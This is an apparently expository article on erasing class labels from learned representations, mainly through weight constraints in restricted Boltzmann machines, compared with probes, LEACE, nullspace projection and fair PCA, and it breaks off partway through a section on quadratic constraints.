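# Removing class labels from learned representations by constraining weights, and measuring what remains

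## Representations, probes and information about a label

Label erasure is the removal of information about one chosen attribute of the data, the label, from the numbers that a machine-learning model computes. The label might be whether a photographed face is smiling, or whether a handwritten digit is a 0 or a 1. Researchers who work on language models usually call the label a concept and its removal concept erasure. One way to erase a label is to constrain the model's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine how it transforms its data, so that a simple classifier can no longer recover the label from the result. A more powerful classifier may still succeed. *Disentangling representations in Restricted Boltzmann Machines without adversaries* (Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz, Cocco and Monasson, 2023) gives a clear example from statistical physics. It constrained the weights of a simple generative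 model on four kinds of data, then measured what classifiers of different sizes could still recover.

One reason to erase a label is to find out whether a model relies on it. A classifier may recover a noun's grammatical number from a language model's internal activity, but a model can carry information that plays no part in its output. Intervening on the activity gives better evidence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) make this point about steering, which means adding a vector to a model's internal activity, in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. If a shift along some direction consistently changes a behaviour, that is evidence that the representation influences the behaviour. Erasure is the reverse test, in which the experimenter removes the information and checks whether the behaviour changes.

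Other people want to keep a protected attribute, such as sex or ethnicity, out of decisions. If a bank scores loan applicants from a representation with no information about sex, then no scoring rule based on that representation alone, however complex, can produce scores that vary with sex. This requirement is strict, and it is not met if simple classifiers fail to recover sex but a more complex one succeeds. Steering a generative model is less demanding. Someone who wants to draw the same face with and without glasses needs a unit that switches the glasses on and off, and it does little harm if traces of the label remain elsewhere. Earlier methods for both purposes often trained a second network, an adversary, to recover the label while the model learned to prevent this. The two networks are hard to train stably, so Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues looked for constraints that need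 no adversary.

### Representations and probes

A representation is the list of numbers that a model computes from a data point. An image of 28 by 28 pixels is 784 numbers, and a model might turn it into 400 others, each a different weighted sum of the pixels. Researchers can test whether a label can be recovered from those 400 numbers by freezing the model and training a separate classifier on the representations of many labelled examples. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, called such classifiers probes and compared them to thermometers, because they take a measurement inside the network without affecting it.

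Alain and Bengio's probes were linear. For a two-class label u, a linear probe multiplies each number I_μ in the representation by a coefficient a_μ, adds the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

P(u = 1 | I) = σ(Σ_μ a_μ I_μ + b), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

A linear probe draws a flat boundary through the space of representations and assigns one label to each side. A probe with a hidden layer computes several weighted sums, passes each through a nonlinear function and then combines the results, so its boundary can bend. A wider hidden layer computes more of these sums, so the boundary can be more complex.

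Linear and nonlinear probes can give very different results on the same representation. Suppose a representation consists of two numbers, x and y, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the label is 1 when they agree and 0 when they differ. Both classes have the same mean, the origin. A line can put three of the four combinations on the correct side, but a linear probe that minimises the usual logarithmic loss has coefficients of zero and predicts a probability of one half for every point. A network with two hidden units can recover the label perfectly. One unit computes max(0, x + y) and the other computes max(0, −x − y), so their sum is 2 when x and y agree and 0 when they differ.

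Researchers disagree about which kind of probe to use. According to *Probing Graph Representations* (2023), advocates of linear probes argue that a simple probe's success shows that later processing can easily use the information, while their opponents reply that a network may encode a property nonlinearly, in which case a linear probe misses it. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, add that a very flexible probe's success may reflect the probe's power more than the representation. That concern matters most for claims that a network has organised information usefully. For erasure, which is a claim that information is absent, a flexible probe is the stricter test, because a linear probe on x and y can fail even when two hidden units can recover the label without error.

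### The restricted Boltzmann machine

The model in the 2023 study is a restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM), a probability distribution over data built from two layers of units. The N visible units v_i hold the data point, for instance one pixel each. The M hidden units h_μ hold the model's internal description of it. In the basic version every unit is either 0 or 1. A weight w_iμ links each visible unit i to each hidden unit μ, and no link joins two units in the same layer, which is the restriction in the name. Each joint configuration has an energy,

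E(v, h) = −Σ_i g_i v_i − Σ_μ θ_μ h_μ − Σ_μ I_μ(v) h_μ,

and a probability P(v, h) = e^(−E(v, h))/Z, where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Low energy means high probability. The biases g_i and θ_μ push single units towards 0 or 1, and the last term couples the layers through

I_μ(v) = Σ_i w_iμ v_i.

A hidden unit's input is the weighted sum it receives from the visible values v, which are the raw data. In most of machine learning "input" means the raw data, but here it means these weighted sums. Together they form the vector I = Wᵀv, the representation to which the constraints and the probes apply.

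Because the hidden units have no links among themselves, each responds only to its own input once the data point is fixed. Comparing the energy at h_μ = 1 with the energy at h_μ = 0 gives

P(h_μ = 1 | v) = σ(θ_μ + I_μ(v)).

With a bias of zero, a hidden unit is on with probability 0.5 when its input is 0 and 0.88 when its input is 2. The input is a fixed function of the data, and the unit's state is a random draw whose probability depends on that input. *The unbearable lightness of Restricted Boltzmann Machines* (Di Sarra, Bravi and Roudi, 2025) includes the bias in the input, which doesn't change what a probe can recover because the bias is the same for every data point. The visible units respond to the hidden units in the same way, and Gibbs sampling generates new data by drawing each layer in turn from the other.

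Training adjusts the weights and biases to make the dataset as probable as possible. It maximises the average of log P(v), the log-likelihood, where P(v) is the sum of P(v, h) over all hidden states. Decelle and Furtlehner (2021), in *Restricted Boltzmann machine*, derive the slope of this average with respect to a single weight:

∂L/∂w_iμ = ⟨v_i h_μ⟩_data − ⟨v_i h_μ⟩_model.

For units that are 0 or 1, the first term is how often units i and μ are on together when the visible layer holds real data, and the second is how often this happens under the model's distribution. When the two match for every pair, the weights stop changing. Computing the second term exactly requires a sum whose length grows exponentially with the number of units, so researchers usually estimate it from chains of Gibbs samples. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues kept 100 such chains running from one update to the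 next.

The label u does not appear in the energy, the likelihood or the slope. If a trained RBM's representation carries information about the label, it is because the label is related to the structure of the data. For example, a model that generates convincing 0s and 1s has to capture the strokes in which they differ.

Deeper networks now often outperform RBMs, as Di Sarra and colleagues acknowledge, but RBMs remain easier to inspect and analyse. They also have an advantage for erasure because only one matrix product separates the representation from the data, so a requirement on the representation becomes an equation that the weights must satisfy.

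### Information in bits

A probe's score depends both on what the representation holds and on how good the probe is. Information theory offers a measure that leaves the probe out. The entropy of a label is the uncertainty about it before one has seen anything else,

H(u) = −Σ_u P(u) log₂ P(u).

Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin. If one class makes up 90 percent of the data, the entropy falls to 0.47 bits, because a guess is already usually right. The conditional entropy H(u | I) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once one knows the representation exactly. The difference is the mutual information:

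MI(u; I) = H(u) − H(u | I).

*The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* (2022) traces this definition to Claude Shannon's 1948 work and applies it to a representation and an attribute. The value is zero only when the representation and the label are statistically independent, and it cannot exceed 1 bit for a balanced two-class label.

Mutual information can be much lower than accuracy suggests. Suppose a representation of a balanced label indicates only one class or the other, and is right nine times in ten. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits, little more than half of the label's 1 bit. In the example of x and y, each variable alone gives 0 bits about the label, but together they give the full bit, none of which a linear probe extracts.

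The mutual information between a representation and a label does not depend on how hard the label is to extract. Alain and Bengio placed linear probes along ResNet-50, a deep image classifier trained on a large collection of photographs. The probes' error fell from 99 percent at the pixels to 31 percent at the last block they tested. Yet the later layers cannot have held more information about the class than the pixels did, since the network computed them from the pixels. The network had put the information into a form that a flat boundary could use. A constraint on weights can leave information in place but in a form that a flat boundary cannot use. Mutual information would distinguish this from true removal, but it is very hard to compute for hundreds of inputs, so researchers use a lower bound obtained from trained classifiers.

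### Why the inputs limit the hidden units

The principle behind the ResNet-50 remark is the data-processing inequality: no processing of a signal, deterministic or random, can increase the information it carries about something else. In an RBM the label relates to the inputs only through the data, and to the hidden states only through the inputs. This makes a chain u → v → I → h, and therefore

MI(u; h) ≤ MI(u; I) ≤ MI(u; v).

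The first inequality follows from writing the information that I and h jointly carry about u in two ways, as MI(u; I) + MI(u; h | I) and as MI(u; h) + MI(u; I | h). MI(u; h | I) is zero because the hidden states depend only on chance once the inputs are fixed. MI(u; I | h) cannot be negative, so MI(u; h) is at most MI(u; I).

Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues give two reasons for constraining the inputs to the hidden units rather than the hidden states. First, the hidden units can carry no more information about the label than their inputs do. Second, the inputs are linear in the weights, so the resulting conditions are simple to write down and enforce.

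The inequality applies to mutual information but not to correlation. Suppose a hidden unit has a bias of −3, and its input is always 0 in one class and equally often +3 or −3 in the other. The mean input is 0 in both classes, so the input is uncorrelated with the label. But the unit switches on about 5 percent of the time in the first class and 25 percent of the time in the second, because the sigmoid turns a difference in spread into a difference in mean. A constraint that removes only the correlation between the inputs and the label therefore does not guarantee that the hidden states are uncorrelated with the label.

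### Where ordinary RBMs keep the label

The study used four datasets:

- CelebA is a collection of 202,599 photographs of celebrities with 40 yes-or-no annotations, such as smiling or wearing glasses, which the researchers reduced to black-and-white images of 64 by 64 pixels.
- The two-dimensional Ising model is a textbook model of a magnet, a square grid of spins that point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours, and its label is whether up or down spins are in the majority.
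- MNIST0/1 consists of the images of 0s and 1s from a standard set of handwritten digits, with the digit as the label.
- The KH domain data are about 49,000 sequences of a protein module that binds DNA and RNA, and the label is whether a sequence comes from a bacterium or from a eukaryote (the group that includes animals, plants and fungi).

The researchers first trained RBMs without constraints and fitted simple classifiers to the hidden-unit inputs. They report an area under the ROC curve above 0.9 on all four datasets. This figure is the probability that the classifier gives a higher score to a random member of one class than to a random member of the other, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They print the full curves only for the digits and the proteins, though, and elsewhere in the paper they give the protein figure as 0.9 rather than above 0.9. Still, the RBMs had clearly learned to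 represent information about the labels, even though they were trained without them.

For each hidden unit, the researchers computed the correlation between its input and the label. In the protein model these correlations were low, so the classifier had to combine many weak signals. Together, weak signals can predict a label much better than any one of them can. If 400 inputs were independent and normally distributed within each class, and each had a correlation of 0.1 with a balanced label, any one of them would give an area under the curve of about 0.56, while their sum would give 0.998. The inputs in a trained RBM are not independent, so the gain will differ, but combining them can still improve the prediction.

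In the spin and digit models, some hidden units correlated noticeably more strongly with the label than others. For the digits, the best linear classifier nevertheless spread its weights over all the hidden units. This is only weak evidence that the label information is itself spread out, since a classifier may use many redundant inputs when a few would do. An experiment on the spins gives stronger evidence. One hidden unit's input correlated most strongly with the majority direction, but setting that unit's state by hand did not flip the majority in the configurations the model then generated. The other units held enough information about the label to preserve the majority direction, so silencing a few strongly correlated units would not erase the label. A constraint meant to remove it has to act on the weights of every hidden unit.

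## The linear constraint and why it stops linear probes

The simplest constraint that acts on every hidden unit requires each unit's input to be uncorrelated with the label. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues turned this requirement into one equation per hidden unit. Write ⟨·⟩ for an average over the dataset. The covariance between the label u and the input I_μ = Σ_i w_iμ v_i is

⟨u I_μ⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨I_μ⟩ = Σ_i w_iμ (⟨u v_i⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨v_i⟩).

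The weights come outside the averages because the input is linear in them. The terms in brackets depend only on the data and the labels, so one can compute them before training starts. Together they form a vector with one component per visible unit,

q⁽¹⁾ = ⟨u v⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨v⟩,

and the input of hidden unit μ is uncorrelated with the label exactly when

w_μ · q⁽¹⁾ = 0.

For a two-class label this vector has a simple meaning. Let p be the share of the data with u = 1, and let m₁ and m₀ be the means of the two classes. Since u is 0 outside class 1, the average ⟨u v⟩ equals p m₁. The overall mean ⟨v⟩ is p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀. Therefore

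q⁽¹⁾ = p m₁ − p[p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀] = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀).

So q⁽¹⁾ is parallel to the line joining the class means, and the class shares affect only its length. Coding the label as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1 would double its length without changing its direction. Neither change affects the constraint, which only requires w_μ to be perpendicular to q⁽¹⁾. This is equivalent to w_μ · m₁ = w_μ · m₀, which means that the hidden unit receives the same average input from both classes.

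For the handwritten digits, q⁽¹⁾ is the average image of a 1 minus the average image of a 0, up to scale. For the Ising model, the grid's opposite edges are joined, so all sites are equivalent and all components of q⁽¹⁾ are equal. The constraint then requires the weights of each hidden unit to sum to zero. Such a unit can respond to a difference between two patches of spins, but adding the same amount to every spin leaves the unit's input unchanged.

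### Keeping the weights orthogonal during training

Training proceeds as usual, with one extra step. After each update of the parameters, the researchers replace the weight matrix W by PW, where

P = Id − q⁽¹⁾q⁽¹⁾ᵀ / |q⁽¹⁾|²

and Id is the identity matrix. For a single weight vector, this means subtracting the component along q⁽¹⁾ and keeping everything else:

w → w − (w · q⁽¹⁾ / |q⁽¹⁾|²) q⁽¹⁾.

The result is the closest weight vector that satisfies the constraint. If the constraint covers only some of the hidden units, the step applies only to their columns of W.

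For example, if two balanced classes have means (2, 1) and (0, 1), then q⁽¹⁾ = ¼ × (2, 0) = (0.5, 0), so the projection sets the first component of every weight vector to zero. A weight vector (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Before the projection, the average input is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10 in the first class and 3 × 0 + 4 × 1 = 4 in the second. Afterwards it is 4 in both.

The main text of the 2023 study describes projecting the gradient, and its supplement describes projecting the weights. The two are equivalent under plain gradient ascent if the weights start orthogonal to q⁽¹⁾. But the researchers used Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight separately, so a step can leave the allowed subspace even when the gradient lies inside it. Projecting the weights after each step returns them to the subspace. This requires one dot product and one subtraction per hidden unit, and the researchers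 report that training takes about as much computation as without the constraint.

Because PW = W after the projection, the inputs to the hidden units satisfy I = Wᵀv = WᵀPv. These inputs are therefore the same as if the component along q⁽¹⁾ had first been deleted from every data point. The visible units' biases remain free, so the model can still match each pixel's average value. The model loses one direction out of N in the connections between the layers.

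The extension to D classes uses a separate 0-or-1 label u_d for each class, equal to 1 for members of class d. Each of these labels has its own vector,

q_d⁽¹⁾ = ⟨u_d v⟩ − ⟨u_d⟩⟨v⟩ = p_d(m_d − ⟨v⟩),

where p_d is the share of class d and m_d its mean. A weight vector orthogonal to all of them gives the same average input for every class. The D vectors add up to zero because each data point belongs to exactly one class, so at most D − 1 of the conditions are independent. Four digits need three. The projection has to remove the whole space that these vectors span. Applying the single-vector projections one after another does not generally achieve this, because removing the component along the second vector can restore some of the component along the first, unless the two are at right angles.

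### Why no linear probe can gain

When each hidden unit has zero correlation with the label, any weighted sum of the units does too. Weak signals therefore can't add up across hundreds of units. The study proves the stronger result that the best linear probe can do no better than one that ignores the representation.

The proof considers a probe that assigns class 1 the probability σ(a · I + b). Training the probe means maximising its average log-likelihood on the labels, whose slopes with respect to b and a are

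⟨u − σ(a · I + b)⟩ and ⟨(u − σ(a · I + b)) I⟩.

Now consider the constant guess, a probe with a = 0 and b = ln(p/(1 − p)). It assigns probability p to class 1 whatever the data point. The slope with respect to b is then p − p = 0, and the slope with respect to a is

⟨u I⟩ − p⟨I⟩ = Wᵀq⁽¹⁾.

If the constraint holds, this slope is zero too. The log-likelihood is concave in a and b, so a point with zero slope is a global maximum, and no choice of coefficients beats the constant guess. If the constraint fails for even one hidden unit, the slope is not zero, and a small step in a along Wᵀq⁽¹⁾ increases the log-likelihood. The constraint is therefore sufficient and necessary to stop a linear probe from beating the constant guess.

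This argument covers the logarithmic loss. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, extended the result to every convex loss. A loss measures how bad a prediction is, and it is convex if the loss at the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their losses. The logarithmic loss, the squared error and the hinge loss of support vector machines are all convex. They call a representation linearly guarded if no linear predictor achieves a lower expected convex loss on the label than a constant guess, and they prove that four conditions are equivalent:

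- The representation is linearly guarded.
- All classes have the same mean representation.
- Every component of the representation has zero covariance with the label.
- Every linear score has the same mean in every class.

The step from equal means to guardedness is short. Let η = a · I + b be any linear score, ℓ(η, u) a convex loss, and m the mean that the classes share. Jensen's inequality, which is the general form of the convexity property above, gives

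E[ℓ(η, u)] ≥ E[ℓ(E[η | u], u)] = E[ℓ(a · m + b, u)].

The middle expression is the loss after replacing every data point with the mean of its class. Since the classes share a mean, every replaced point has the same score, a · m + b. Every linear predictor therefore does no better than some constant guess. To prove the converse, Belrose and colleagues assume that no linear predictor beats a constant guess under the logarithmic loss, set the slopes to zero as in the argument for the RBM, and deduce that the class means are equal.

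Belrose and colleagues also characterise every linear edit that produces a linearly guarded representation. If a representation x has covariance vector c with the label u, then replacing x by Ax + d, for a fixed matrix A and vector d, produces a linearly guarded representation if and only if Ac = 0. This follows from Cov(Ax + d, u) = A Cov(x, u). The RBM constraint is an instance of this theorem. The starting representation is the raw data v, whose covariance with the label is q⁽¹⁾, and the matrix is Wᵀ, so the condition becomes Wᵀq⁽¹⁾ = 0. The theorem is stated for square matrices, but its proof uses only linearity, so it also holds for a matrix that turns N visible values into M hidden-unit inputs.

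### Editing a finished representation

Most work on concept erasure edits the representation after training, without changing the model's weights. The null-space theorem makes it easy to compare the main methods. For a two-class label, let c again be the covariance vector between the representation and the label, which is parallel to the difference between the class means.

Mean projection subtracts the component of x along c:

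x → x − c (c · x)/(c · c).

This is the RBM's projection applied to a finished representation instead of a weight vector. It sends c to zero, so it guards the label in a single step. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) proposed it in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* as a faster alternative to iterative nullspace projection.

*Null It Out* (2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection. The method trains a linear classifier to predict the label, removes the classifier's direction w from the representation, trains a new classifier on what is left, and repeats. Each round performs

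x → x − w (w · x)/(w · w).

As the paper notes, one round is usually not enough, because later classifiers can often still predict the label better than chance. The null-space theorem explains why. A classifier's best direction w depends on the correlations within each class as well as the class means, so w is generally not parallel to c, and removing w does not send c to zero.

In the two-dimensional example, the class means are still (2, 1) and (0, 1), and both classes are now normally distributed with variance 1 in each coordinate and a correlation of 0.5 between the coordinates. The best linear classifier has a direction proportional to (2, −1) and classifies 88 percent of points correctly. Removing that direction leaves only the coordinate along (1, 2). The class means still differ there, and a second classifier is correct 65 percent of the time. Removing the second classifier's direction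 too leaves no dimensions. Mean projection would remove only the first of the original coordinates and keep the second, which has the same distribution in both classes.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues compared their single projection, called mean projection, with 35 rounds of the iterative method in experiments on gender in word representations. Mean projection guarded the label about as well and disturbed the rest of the space less, with fewer changes among the nearest neighbours of randomly chosen words. But the iterative method improved scores on a test of word similarity and did better on WEAT, a measure of biased associations between groups of words. The researchers think it unlikely that these gains came from removing subtler traces of gender, partly because most of the effects appeared after the representation was already linearly guarded.

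Mean projection guards the label, but it can change the representation more than necessary. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the edit with the smallest mean squared change among all linear edits that guard the label. Let μ be the mean of x and Σ its covariance matrix, and suppose that Σ has an inverse. For a two-class label the formula of Belrose and colleagues reduces to

x → x − c (s · (x − μ))/(s · c), where s = Σ⁻¹c.

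Like mean projection, LEACE moves each point along c, but it determines how far from s, the direction of the best least-squares classifier. The general LEACE formula describes the same operation as rescaling the data so that every direction has equal variance, projecting orthogonally, and then undoing the rescaling. The result is an oblique projection, which moves points onto the allowed subspace at an angle.

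In the two-dimensional example, LEACE replaces the first coordinate x₁ with 1 + 0.5(x₂ − 1), its best linear prediction from the second. Mean projection discards x₁, including the part that x₂ predicts. Belrose and colleagues give an example with a larger difference. One number is +1 or −1 at random, and the second is the first plus an independent label of +1 or −1. Setting the second number to zero prevents linear probes from predicting the label, with a mean squared change of 2. Replacing it with a copy of the first works equally well, with a mean squared change of 1.

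With several classes, iterative nullspace projection can remove far more dimensions than LEACE. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, from the representations of the language model BERT. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of tags. Twenty rounds of iterative nullspace projection removed 360, and a classifier could still predict the tags more accurately than by always guessing the most common one.

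An oblique projection can lengthen a vector, which an orthogonal projection never does. When the researchers applied LEACE at every layer of some language models, the vectors at certain layers grew until the computation broke down. They fixed this by using a weighted average of the LEACE matrix and an orthogonal projection that also guarded the label. Both matrices send c to zero, so their weighted average does too, and the guarantee still holds.

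Applying a linear edit A to the hidden-unit inputs Wᵀv of a trained RBM is equivalent to replacing its weights W with WAᵀ, since A(Wᵀv) = (WAᵀ)ᵀv. If the edit guards the label, the new weights satisfy the same equation as those of a constrained machine. Constrained training, however, lets the rest of the model adjust. It uses the likelihood to find the best-fitting weights among all those orthogonal to q⁽¹⁾, so the choice between an orthogonal and an oblique projection matters much less. The advantage of editing is that it needs only means and covariances and works on a model that someone else has already trained.

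### Fair PCA and adversarial training

Two other methods build the requirement into training. Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data by a few weighted sums, choosing their weights, called loading vectors, so that the sums retain as much variance as possible. *Efficient fair PCA for fair representation learning* (Kleindessner, Donini and colleagues, 2023) adds the condition that every loading vector be orthogonal to the covariance between the data and a protected attribute. This is the same equation as the RBM constraint, applied to loading vectors instead of weight vectors, but fair PCA maximises variance instead of likelihood. Belrose and colleagues point out that fair PCA therefore also guarantees linear guardedness.

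Adversarial training pursues the same goal less directly. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues write it for an RBM as

maximise over the RBM: L − α × (maximum over the classifier of L_class),

where L is the log-likelihood of the data, L_class is the log-likelihood of a classifier that predicts the label from the inputs, and α sets the weight of the penalty. If the classifier can be any function at all, its best score is MI(u; I) − H(u), so the objective penalises the mutual information directly. In practice the classifier is a network with limited capacity, so it may miss part of that information.

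If the classifier is linear, it does not need to be trained. Its best score is never below −H(u), because it can always make the constant guess, and equals −H(u) exactly when Wᵀq⁽¹⁾ = 0. Imposing this constraint keeps the classifier's best score at that minimum throughout training, which corresponds to making α arbitrarily large. With a finite α, training could allow some leakage if that improved the RBM's fit. JuliaHub's page for the researchers' software, *AdvRBMs Julia package*, describes the conditions as adversarial constraints.

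The constraint on q⁽¹⁾ also guarantees protection against every linear probe, including those nobody has trained yet, but not against nonlinear probes. By contrast, a model trained against one adversary may still reveal the label to another. Belrose and colleagues cite work by Elazar and Goldberg, who found that newly trained adversaries could often recover attributes that adversarial training was supposed to have removed.

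### High accuracy without any gain in convex loss

Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers convex loss, not accuracy. Suppose a representation is a single number and the classes are balanced. In class 1 the number is +1 with probability 0.9 and −9 with probability 0.1. In class 0 the signs are reversed. Both classes have mean 0 (for class 1, 0.9 − 0.9 = 0), so the representation is linearly guarded. Yet guessing class 1 whenever the number is positive, and class 0 otherwise, is right 90 percent of the time.

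The theorem still holds because it covers convex losses, and accuracy, which counts every mistake equally however large, is not convex. A logistic probe with a positive coefficient gains a little on the 90 percent of points at +1 and −1 but loses heavily on the rest, where it is confidently wrong. Raising the coefficient from 0 to 0.1 increases its average loss from 1 bit to about 1.016 bits. The best coefficient is therefore zero, and the usual linear probe will not detect the label. A nonlinear probe can recover the label without error, since each of the four values occurs in only one class.

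The same construction works for any accuracy below 100 percent, if the exceptions are rare and extreme enough. It cannot reach 100 percent, because a linear score that separates the classes perfectly must have different means in the two classes. Extreme values are not always necessary. If both classes are normally distributed around zero and one is much wider than the other, a threshold just above the narrow class correctly classifies nearly all of that class and about half of the wide one, for an accuracy of almost 75 percent. Matching the class covariances, as the quadratic constraint does, would prevent this second case.

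He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that a linear score can rank the members of two classes better than chance even when the class means are equal. In the example with ±1 and ±9, using the number itself as the score gives an area under the ROC curve of 0.81. However, a linear probe fully fitted under logarithmic loss outputs a constant, so its area on the fitting data is exactly 0.5.

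This gap matters for decisions about people. The fourth of Belrose and colleagues' equivalent conditions, that every linear score has the same mean in every class, is a form of statistical parity, a standard fairness requirement. But it applies only to the average score. A bank that approved every applicant with a positive score would approve 90 percent of class 1 and 10 percent of class 0, even though both classes have the same average score.

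Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022), in *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, therefore define a separate guarantee for accuracy. It requires that no linear classifier exceed the accuracy of the best constant guess by more than a small amount ε. They prove that when this guarantee holds and the two classes of the protected attribute are equally common, the decisions of any two-class linear classifier are nearly independent of the attribute. The absolute difference between the two groups' rates of each decision, summed over both decisions, is at most 4ε. In the example ε would have to be at least 0.4, so the bound would be at least 1.6, which rules out little because the sum can never exceed 2.

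The new definition is motivated by a classifier that always gives the correct label a probability slightly above one half. It is always right, yet its logarithmic loss is nearly that of a constant guess. This shows that one classifier can be accurate despite a high loss, but it doesn't show that a guarded representation can be perfectly separable. If a linear classifier were always right, scaling up its coefficients would bring its loss close to zero. The example with ±1 and ±9 does not have this weakness, since no choice of coefficients improves on the constant guess there.

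### Recovering the label through a classifier with several classes

A model's user may never try to predict the erased label and may only train a linear classifier for another task. Ravfogel and colleagues show that when this other task has more than two classes, the classifier's predictions can still carry information about the erased label, even if the representation is linearly guarded.

Their main example has the same layout as the earlier case of x and y, with a cluster of data in each quadrant and the same label in diagonally opposite quadrants. A two-class linear probe does no better there than a constant prediction, but a four-class linear model can predict the quadrant. It gives the four classes the scores x + y, −x + y, −x − y and x − y, each multiplied by a large constant, and chooses the class with the highest score. The quadrant determines the label, so a second classifier that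 receives only the predicted quadrant can recover the label perfectly.

Each model in this chain is linear except for its last step, which picks the highest score. That nonlinear step lets a linear probe use information that it could not use before. By the data-processing inequality, processing data cannot increase mutual information, but it can increase the information that a restricted family of classifiers can use. Ravfogel and colleagues generalise the example to any data that linear boundaries divide into K regions with one label value each. For such data, there is a K-class linear model whose predictions let a linear classifier extract almost the full bit.

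The result is more favourable with two classes. The researchers prove that a two-class classifier's predictions cannot leak more than the representation does. However, the proof covers only a simplified family of models whose output probability is either δ or 1 − δ. It also requires the representation to be guarded against this family already, which equal class means do not ensure. In the example with ±1 and ±9, a model that outputs 0.9 above zero and 0.1 below it extracts 0.53 bits about the label.

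To see how much leaks in practice, they used short biographies annotated with gender and profession, encoded with BERT. They removed gender with RLACE, which finds an orthogonal projection by training it against a linear classifier. They then trained two-class classifiers on the edited representations for 15 pairs of professions. Classifiers trained to predict the profession leaked little about gender. Others, trained to leak gender, leaked somewhat more, but still less than a probe could extract from the original representations.

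The results changed once the classifier had more classes. The researchers trained models with 2 to 64 classes so that the predicted class would reveal gender, and 4 to 8 classes were enough to recover it almost perfectly. These models did not predict professions; they were in effect small neural networks with 4 to 8 hidden units, trained as nonlinear probes. The experiment therefore shows that gender was still present and that a small network could easily recover it. It is weaker evidence that an ordinary profession classifier would reveal gender by accident.

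### Estimating the class means from few labels

The argument so far assumes that the class means are known. In practice they are estimated from a sample, and a constraint that equalises the sample means leaves a small difference between the class means of new data. He et al. analyse this difference for LEACE. After all directions are rescaled to equal variance, the squared difference is proportional to d/n when the label's original signal is strong compared with the sampling error, where d is the number of dimensions and n is the number of examples used to fit the edit. On face images, linear probes tested on new data reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.538 to 0.554 after LEACE. A probe scored on the fitting data would have given 0.5 by construction, so that check provides no evidence about new data.

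Training an RBM requires labels only to estimate q⁽¹⁾, and the rest of training can use unlabelled data. Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues therefore tested how good the estimate is when labels are scarce. They measured the overlap φ, the cosine of the angle between q⁽¹⁾ computed from a small labelled sample and q⁽¹⁾ computed from all the labels. An overlap of 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction.

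Suppose the sample has n examples from each class, and let C₁ and C₀ be the covariance matrices within the classes. The difference between the sample means has the right average, m₁ − m₀, plus random noise. The expected squared length of the noise is Tr(C₁ + C₀)/n, where the trace Tr adds up the variances of all the pixels. The noise makes the estimated vector longer without, on average, increasing its component along the true direction, so the cosine is approximately

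φ ≈ [1 + Tr(C₁ + C₀)/(n|m₁ − m₀|²)]^(−1/2).

The overlap is high if the classes are far apart relative to their spread, or if there are many labels. The study's main text prints this formula with 1/B in place of 1/n and defines B as the total number of labelled examples, half from each class. But the derivation in its Appendix H draws B examples from each class. If B is the total, then n = B/2 and the factor should be 2/B. As printed, the main text's formula gives half the number of labels actually needed for a given overlap.

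On the digits 0 and 1, the researchers averaged the overlap over 100 random samples of each size. The average never fell below about 0.6, and the formula closely matched the measured curve. If that lowest value came from one labelled example per class, the formula implies an overlap of about 0.92 with ten per class and 0.99 with a hundred.

Even when the overlap φ is high, weights orthogonal to the estimated vector can still pick up the part of the true mean difference that lies outside the estimated direction. That part has a fraction √(1 − φ²) of the true difference's length, which is 80 percent at an overlap of 0.6, 39 percent at 0.92, and about 14 percent at 0.99. Erasing a label therefore requires more labeled examples than the overlap alone might suggest.

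The researchers tested a less demanding use, steering generation with few labels. They estimated q⁽¹⁾ from two small labelled samples, one extremely small, and trained an RBM with each estimate, constraining every hidden unit except one. In both machines, the state of the unconstrained unit correlated with the generated digit, although the digits were noisier with the smaller sample. They did not report how well a probe could recover the digit from the constrained inputs, so the test supports steering with few labels but does not show whether the constraint erased the label information.

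The researchers also compared the method with training separate RBMs on the few labelled 0s and the few labelled 1s. These RBMs overfitted and gave much higher likelihoods to their training images than to new ones. The partially constrained RBM, which also learned from the unlabelled images, gave similar likelihoods to both. Sampling fewer labels from the protein data led to similar results for the overlap and for steering. Label scarcity is a practical concern for the protein data because the researchers could find reliable labels for only about 10 percent of the sequences.

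## Quadratic and higher-order constraints

The linear constraint gives each hidden-unit input the same average in both classes, but it doesn't constrain the averages of products of inputs. For example, two inputs, I₁ and I₂, might each average zero in both classes but tend to have the same sign in class 1 and opposite signs in class 0. Their product is then positive on average in class 1 and negative in class 0. I₁ and I₂ alone don't help a linear probe predict the label, but adding I₁I₂ as a third feature does. Squares can reveal the label too, because I₁² is larger on average in a class where I₁ varies more. A network with a hidden layer can approximate these products and squares, so it can use both differences.

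Fernandez-de-Cossio-Diaz and colleagues therefore introduced a second constraint, which requires products of inputs to be uncorrelated with the label. For hidden units μ and ν, the covariance between the product and the label is

⟨u I_μ I_ν⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨I_μ I_ν⟩ = Σ_ij w_iμ w_jν (⟨u v_i v_j⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨v_i v_j⟩).

The terms in brackets again depend only on the data and the labels. They form a symmetric matrix with one row and one column per visible unit,

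q⁽²⁾ = ⟨u v vᵀ⟩ − ⟨u⟩⟨v vᵀ⟩,

and the quadratic constraint is

w_μᵀ q⁽²⁾ w_ν = 0 for all pairs μ, ν,

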